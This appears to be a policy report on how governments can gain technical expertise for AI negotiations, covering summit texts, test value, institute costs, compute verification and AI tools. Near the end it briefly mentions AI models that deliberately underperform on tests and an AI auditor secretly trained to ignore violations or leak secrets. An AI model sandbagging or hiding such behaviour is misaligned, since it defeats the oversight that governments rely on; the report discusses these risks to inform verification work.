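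Trump said the same day that he opposed strong regulation to "control and suppress" the technology and would not allow it, BigGo Finance reported. His negotiators may therefore have little room to agree on duties for companies, whatever their experts advise. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss such duties next, including what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He points out that an alert channel helps only after something has gone wrong. The leaders are due to meet again at the Group of Twenty (G20) summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are likely to take up much of the time.

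### Talks with more countries at the table

The other 191 members of the United Nations are not part of these talks, but they can take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside AI for Good, a large technology conference organised by another UN body. The timing made it easier for delegates to meet engineers, but no rule requires a government to include someone who can assess a model in its delegation.

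The dialogue covers only civilian AI, and governments accepted no limits there that anyone would have to verify. The UN's scientific panel gave the delegates general expert knowledge. A delegate without technical colleagues could learn from the panel that tests are unreliable, but would have had nobody to ask about a particular test.

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 have produced more technical language, but their texts still contain very little that a government could check.

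| Text | Who accepted it | Most technical promise | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Build a shared scientific understanding of risks from frontier models | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Work towards thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe | None |
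| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including one from China | Set risk thresholds, and do not develop or release a model that cannot be kept within them | None required |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Study AI's effects on energy use and jobs | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Share testing tools and benchmarks voluntarily | None |

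The strictest promise came from the companies, in the Seoul commitments. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own models have crossed them, so it could technically keep its promise by choosing a threshold that none of its models will reach for years. If governments turned the promise into a treaty, they would need inspectors who could decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

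The texts have also become less technical as more countries have joined. The Bletchley and Seoul summits focused on dangerous abilities, while Paris and New Delhi gave more attention to access and economic development. This may reflect the new participants' priorities more than a shortage of experts, since many poorer countries see little reason to devote a summit to models they do not make. Britain, which had more testers than almost any other government, declined to sign in Paris partly because it thought the text did not adequately address national security.

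It is hard to find out who advises the ministers at these summits. The published list for Bletchley named the governments, companies, universities and campaign groups that took part, but not the members of each national delegation. Many of the experts there represented themselves or their employers. China has usually sent a vice minister from its science ministry to such meetings, but diplomats led its team in Geneva, and a trade negotiator leads its team in the talks with Washington. Leadership of the American side has changed in much the same way. Each new team has to learn the subject again unless the previous one passes on what it knows.

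Government testers meet regularly through the international network of AI institutes, but they have no mandate to negotiate. The seismologists who worked on the test ban did so under the disarmament committee, so the diplomats who needed their results had also commissioned them. The AI institutes have no comparable link to the summits or the UN dialogue.

Outsiders learn even less from regional meetings. Before the leaders arrived in Shenzhen, Chen Xu, a Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks, said that APEC members had reached "an important consensus" on the safe and responsible use of AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). That could cover anything from a shared slogan to a common test. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, which Xi promoted at the 2025 APEC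 summit. Such a body could give its members technical help, but they would then depend on Beijing much as others depend on Washington.

Britain may have the best chance to bring testers and negotiators together, because it is due to hold the G20 presidency in 2027. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, discusses Britain's influence. The G20 includes the United States, China and large developing countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. Its host sets much of the agenda and can choose whom to invite to the preparatory meetings. Britain could therefore have its AI Security Institute explain a test to all the members before their diplomats discuss a text.

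The G20 works by consensus, however, so any member can block a proposal. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the United States would be the most likely to block common rules. It might accept a more modest proposal, such as a shared format for reporting AI incidents. Officials would still need technical staff to write the form, because governments would learn nothing useful from one with the wrong questions.

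## What should a government build, and how good must it be?

Technical staff help a delegation only if their work can change its decisions. An invented example shows how good a test must be to change one.

### An invented example

A delegation has to choose between a weak and a strict clause on a new AI model. The delegation puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.3. If the model is dangerous, the country will lose 100 under the weak clause, in whatever unit the government uses to compare harms. If the model is safe, the country will lose 20 in benefits under the strict clause. There is no loss in the other two cases.

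Without a test, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30 under the weak clause and 0.7 × 20 = 14 under the strict clause, so the delegation should choose the strict clause.

Now suppose the government can test the model first. A good test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, and a poor one catches 50 percent. Both clear 90 percent of safe models.

| | Good test | Poor test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model is dangerous and the test catches it | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
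| Probability that the model is dangerous and the test clears it | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Probability that the model is safe and the test raises an alarm | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Probability that the model is safe and the test clears it | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Cost of the strict clause after an alarm | 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cost of the weak clause after an all-clear | 0.06 × 100 = 6 | 0.15 × 100 = 15 |
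| Cost of the strict clause after an all-clear | 0.63 × 20 = 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Lowest total cost | 1.4 + 6 = 7.4 | 1.4 + 12.6 = 14 |

After an alarm, the strict clause is the better choice with either test. After an all-clear from the good test, the delegation can safely switch to the weak clause, which cuts its expected loss from 14 to 7.4. After an all-clear from the poor test, the model still has a 19 percent chance of being dangerous, so the strict clause remains the better choice. The poor test therefore never changes the delegation's decision, and the expected loss stays at 14.

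If s is the share of dangerous models that a test catches, the test is worth having only when

0.3 × (1 − s) × 100 < 12.6,

which means that s must be above 0.58. Improving a test from 30 to 50 percent would gain this delegation nothing. If it trusted the poor test and accepted the weak clause after every all-clear, its expected cost would be 1.4 + 15 = 16.4, which is worse than having no test at all.

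A team can fall below the 58 percent line just because it is short of money. If every dangerous model succeeds at an attack in 5 percent of its attempts, a team needs to run 17 attempts per model to catch just over 58 percent of such models, and 32 to catch 81 percent. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that cheap tests may understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

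A poorly equipped team can still be useful when it finds something. An alarm from the poor test raises the probability of danger from 30 to 68 percent. This matters most to a delegation that was going to accept the weak clause. A delegation that put the danger at only 10 percent, for example, would accept that clause, with an expected loss of 10. The poor test would cut the loss to 6.8, because the delegation would reject the clause after an alarm. A small team should therefore look for a few dangers that it can demonstrate and others can reproduce, and avoid vouching for a model's safety.

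Tests run by others are also useful only if their results could change what a delegation does. A company's statement that its model is safe gives the delegation no reason to change its position if the company would have said so whatever it found. An engineer in the ministry can judge whether the statement deserves any weight if the company explains how many attempts it made to find problems and what tools it used.

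A real delegation won't know these probabilities exactly, but it can try several values and see whether its choice changes. The example also shows why governments might share a test. The good test saves this country 6.6. If it cost 10, the country should not buy it alone, but two countries in the same position could each pay 5 and both gain.

### What the options cost

A small group of advisers is the cheapest option. At the salaries the British institute advertised in 2025, five technical advisers would cost between £325,000 and £725,000 a year. They could question a company's test, check a definition and estimate what a rule would cost at home. They could rerun published tests on open models, but they could not build a hard new test in time for a negotiation.

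A full testing institute costs about a hundred times as much. AISI has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent ministry, DSIT. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The American centre operates with far less. It has 20 to 30 full-time staff and has received $30 million in total since 2024, with no regular annual budget, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The think tank, which supports the Trump administration, wants Congress to give the centre $50 million to $100 million a year. Institutes' budgets are easy to compare wrongly because governments often announce several years' funding as a single total, as with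 the figures usually quoted for Singapore and Canada.

Ten governments could pool their money to run an institute on the British scale for £6.6 million a year each. So far governments have agreed to share results and methods but not an institute, so Britain's partners learn only what it chooses to pass on. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). A month later AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and work together on good testing practice.

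Members of a pooled institute would have to agree on who may see results from unreleased models, and a company willing to share those results with one government may not be willing to share them with ten. Members would also have different interests in a negotiation. The shared law office for trade disputes in Geneva avoids this second problem by advising each country confidentially on its own case, and an AI institute could do the same. A regional institute might find it easier to agree on priorities and to test models in local languages, but its members might all lack the same skills.

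Governments can also hire outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the European Commission's €9.08 million tender has six lots. Four match the risks in the EU's code of practice, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and a fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

The lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons went to a group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. SecureBio (2026), one of its members, will spend three years supplying ready-made biological tests, designing new ones and comparing models' scores with those of human experts. If the other lots also last three years, the programme will cost about €3 million a year. SecureBio has also won a contract from the American centre. That gives it useful experience, but Brussels and Washington might agree about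 a model because they bought similar tests from the same supplier.

Legal rights of access cost little to create, but the laws take years to pass, as the EU's did, and a government needs skilled staff or contractors to use those rights. A developer might also leave a small country's market rather than comply.

Governments need public computing power to test open models on their own machines. A mid-sized system costs tens of millions of pounds. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* puts the price of upgrading Cambridge University's DAWN supercomputer at £36 million. Even rich governments can be short of machines secure enough for secret work. In 2025 the US military command for the Middle East acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for its classified network, and its chief data officer said he knew of nowhere else in the Defense Department with as many. By then,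 companies were building data centres with tens of thousands of these chips.

| Option | Example of cost | Time to build | Independence | Negotiating jobs it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five advisers | £0.3–0.7 million a year in pay | Months | Free to criticise, but reliant on other people's tests | Definitions, questions about claims, costs at home |
| Full testing institute | £66 million a year (Britain) | Months for simple tests, years for difficult ones | High, if it keeps its access to models | Most jobs, including tests of new models and analysis of incidents |
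| Pooled institute | £6.6 million a year each for ten members | Probably years, because members must agree on its rules | Higher against companies, but shared with other members | Tests and technical advice |
| Outside evaluators | About €3 million a year (EU) | Several months to hire | Lower if they also work for developers | Specialised tests |
| Legal right of access | Small in itself | Years | High against companies, low against a foreign government that forbids access | Evidence for testing claims and incidents |
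| Public computing | £36 million for one upgrade | Months for a server, longer for a supercomputer | High | Tests of open models, repeats of declared work |

A large state, or the EU acting as one, can afford a full institute. It should also give the institute legal access and secure computing, because each of the three is much less useful without the others.

A middle-sized state such as Canada or South Korea could employ a few dozen testers of its own and lead on one danger or one part of verification. It might join a pooled institute for the rest and hire contractors for skills it needs only occasionally. Copying the whole British institute would be expensive and would mostly repeat tests that Britain already publishes.

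A small state should start with three to five advisers who stay in their jobs long enough to attend several rounds of talks. It should then take a share in a pooled institute. Buying a supercomputer before hiring anyone who can use it would be a mistake, since the advisers could rent the computing power they need for most tests.

### Verification without a frontier model

A country that will never build a frontier model can still become important in verification, because rivals that distrust each other need equipment and inspectors that both accept. Sweden gained its role in the test ban talks by paying for seismology that the nuclear powers also needed.

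*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did a developer produce its model as it declared? Does the model have the properties the agreement requires? Is anyone using a known data centre for undeclared work? Does anyone have hidden chips? The paper proposes six largely independent sets of methods to answer these questions, so that a cheat would have to defeat all six. It considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

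A proposed treaty gives an idea of the precision required. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, a run at the upper limit takes

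10^24 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds,

or about 700,000 hours of work for one chip. A data centre with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for only 90 percent of them, the missing tenth would be enough for a prohibited run.

Hidden data centres are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that, as the computing needed for dangerous models fell, finding hidden chips would be the first task to become impossible. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, a site a tenth of that size could complete the prohibited run in a month. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China.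 The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller or unknown owners.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Very few companies can make the chips. Three firms produce the fast memory the chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Even without frontier models of their own, the Dutch and South Korean governments could therefore contribute records that both Washington and Beijing would want.

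| Method | How it works | Readiness | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Inspectors count a data centre's chips and install cameras to show that none leave | Usable now, if the host lets them in | Data-centre technicians, inspectors |
| Tracking chips | Officials follow each chip from the factory to a known site | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold | Auditors, customs officers |
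| Satellites and electricity records | Analysts look for cooling equipment and heavy power use | Usable now for large sites | Image analysts, power engineers |
| Functions built into chips | The chip counts its operations, or keeps a record of its work | Years away in a form that rivals could trust | Chip designers, cryptographers |
| Network taps | A device samples the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | In development, and the strongest versions need new hardware | Network and security engineers |
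| Power sensors and repeated work | Sensors measure each chip's electricity use, and a trusted computer repeats parts of the declared work | In development | Electrical and machine-learning engineers |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Employees report violations or answer inspectors' questions | Usable now, but of uncertain reliability | Lawyers, interviewers who understand AI |
| National intelligence | Agencies intercept messages, recruit sources or enter networks | In use now, but hard for others to check | Intelligence analysts with technical training |

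The methods that need the least trust between governments are the least ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods and cited an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. Even if work began now, a treaty could not rely on them before about 2032. The H100 chip already has counters that record its operations, but its makers designed them to find faults, and a cheating government could probably alter the readings.

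A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server whose location is known. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. But this works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key. Someone with the key could use a computer near the server to answer while the chip ran in another country.

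To check a declared training run, inspectors could ask for copies of the model saved at intervals and repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training. If 5 percent of the stretches were false, checking 50 of them would give inspectors a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might submit convincing results that it never computed, so inspectors would need further tests to catch that. They would also need a secure computer that both sides trusted.

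Power sensors could show whether chips were doing more than their owner had declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current in one Nvidia H200, and the published recordings include training hidden in work that the operator had declared as answering users' requests. Software that recognises training has reached 95 percent accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to deceive it. Even reliable software could miss chips at sites that inspectors don't monitor. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant site before they could be confident, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

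If neither side trusts the monitoring, they can turn the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, in which inspectors from a rival state confirm that the machines have no power. Shutting them down would end the income from ordinary use. Better verification lets harmless work continue, so it has economic value even to governments that care little about the treaty.

Employees can reveal things that sensors miss. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. It is hard to keep a secret among so many people, but a government could give the forbidden work to a small group and watch it closely. Companies may also need fewer engineers as AI does more of their research, which would leave fewer people to report a violation.

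Baker and colleagues suggest that weaker states could rely on stronger ones for intelligence. If the United States and China both joined a treaty, each would have a reason to catch the other cheating, so a third country might trust them to do it. But the third country would again be deferring to stronger states, and such deference has failed before. For years, American officials used poor estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit on nuclear tests. A third country would be safer if it could examine some of the evidence itself.

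Smaller states could train inspectors, build sensors or host the secure computer on which rivals repeat each other's work. They could also pay people to try to break the proposed devices before a treaty depends on them. This need not cost much. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security chip that had been certified as highly secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain's institute to take up this kind of work, because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers and could act as an honest broker.

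Technical work would not guarantee influence over the rules. In the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, the United States and China are the only initial members of the governing council, and each keeps its own means of verification. A third country could supply the best sensors and have no vote on the limits they help enforce. Verification engineers also cannot say which limits would make the world safer. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record a data centre's traffic as evidence of what it did, but not how to decide what it should be allowed to do.

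### Are there enough experts?

Bonuses do little to close the gap in pay between governments and AI companies. The America First Policy Institute puts the normal ceiling on American officials' pay, including bonuses, at $250,600, while the median software engineer at leading AI companies earns more than $500,000. Officials may also have to sell their technology shares, which can cost them more than the lower salary.

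Many people are still interested in working for the government. In December 2025 the US government announced the Tech Force, which places 1,000 technical specialists at a time in federal agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. Expressing interest is easy, and the programme covers far more than AI, so this does not prove that enough good AI testers would join. But it suggests that slow hiring and dull jobs, which governments can change, are part of the problem.

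The think tank also proposes a reserve of specialists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. For a small state, such people might be the only affordable source of very specialised skills. They should not test their own employer's model or advise on a clause that would affect it.

Verification can draw on a wider pool of people than frontier model testing can. Power engineers, chip security researchers, auditors and former nuclear or chemical inspectors have most of the skills it needs, and few of them have job offers from companies like OpenAI. A country with a good engineering university could probably build a verification team sooner than it could build a model testing team.

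### Can companies capture the testers?

Britain's institute had close ties to AI companies from the start. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government could hardly have learned what the newest models could do without talking to the companies that made them, but those companies also helped to shape how the government understood the problem.

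Newer arrangements involve more money. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but a laboratory that builds its work around their models will find it harder to criticise the companies or switch to another supplier.

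Advisers can also move into lobbying. In a published letter, a UK parliamentary committee expressed concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a global lobbying role. He also chaired ARIA, the state research agency that Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest as a partner for the institute's verification work.

In the invented example, a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models saves the country 6.6. If pressure from companies led the testers to catch only 50 percent, and the delegation did not notice, the country would be 2.4 worse off than with no test. A government can reduce this risk by publishing its test methods, disclosing gifts from companies, limiting how soon testers may join a company they have tested, and paying another institute to repeat some of the work. These rules would make hiring harder, so they should be strictest for the people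 who sign off on results.

### Could AI tools replace the experts?

A ministry can already ask an AI model to compare draft treaties, explain a technical report or write the code for a test. This could help small delegations most, because they have the fewest people to read everything. Five advisers with good tools may do work that once needed 20. But larger delegations will have the same tools, more computing power to run them and perhaps models that nobody else can use. A small state could therefore know far more than before and still know less than the larger states it negotiates with.

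AI could also help to verify an agreement. Baker and colleagues compare three ways to examine a rival's model and data. Fixed software needs designers who can foresee every trick. Human auditors can follow up on a suspicious result, but they may remember secrets they learn. An AI auditor could also follow up, but report only whether the rival had complied, and both sides could then erase its records. Scher and Thiergart think a "mutually trusted AI system" would be very useful for this, but say it depends on favourable developments in AI.

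Both sides would have to be sure that nobody had trained the auditor to ignore certain violations or smuggle out secrets. They could agree on an open model, inspect how its developers had trained it and run it on a computer that both guarded. But experts cannot yet reliably find hidden behaviour in a model, as the British institute learned when it tried to detect models that deliberately underperformed.

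A ministry that uses a commercial model faces the same question of control. The company decides which version the ministry gets, which topics are off limits and when the model changes. It may also be able to see the ministry's questions. A delegation that asked an American model whether an American company's safety claim was plausible might get a biased answer and reveal its negotiating position.

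Another government can also cut off the tool. In June 2026, American export controls stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords complained that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that more such restrictions may follow. A delegation that had replaced its engineers with such a model could lose its technical advice in the middle of a negotiating round.

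Open models are safer in this respect, but a ministry should use more than one, from developers in different countries, and keep the same versions throughout a negotiation. If two models each miss a fifth of the flaws in a set of documents and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 4 percent. That figure could be close to 20 percent if the models learned from similar data, because they may then miss many of the same flaws.

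The ministry can measure how well AI models find errors in safety reports before it relies on them. It could collect old reports with known errors, add some sound ones, and count how many errors each model finds and how many it reports where there are none. Laboratories that analyse samples for chemical weapons take tests of this kind every year. The ministry would still need a few engineers of its own to choose the reports, keep them out of the models' training data and repeat the test whenever a model changes.
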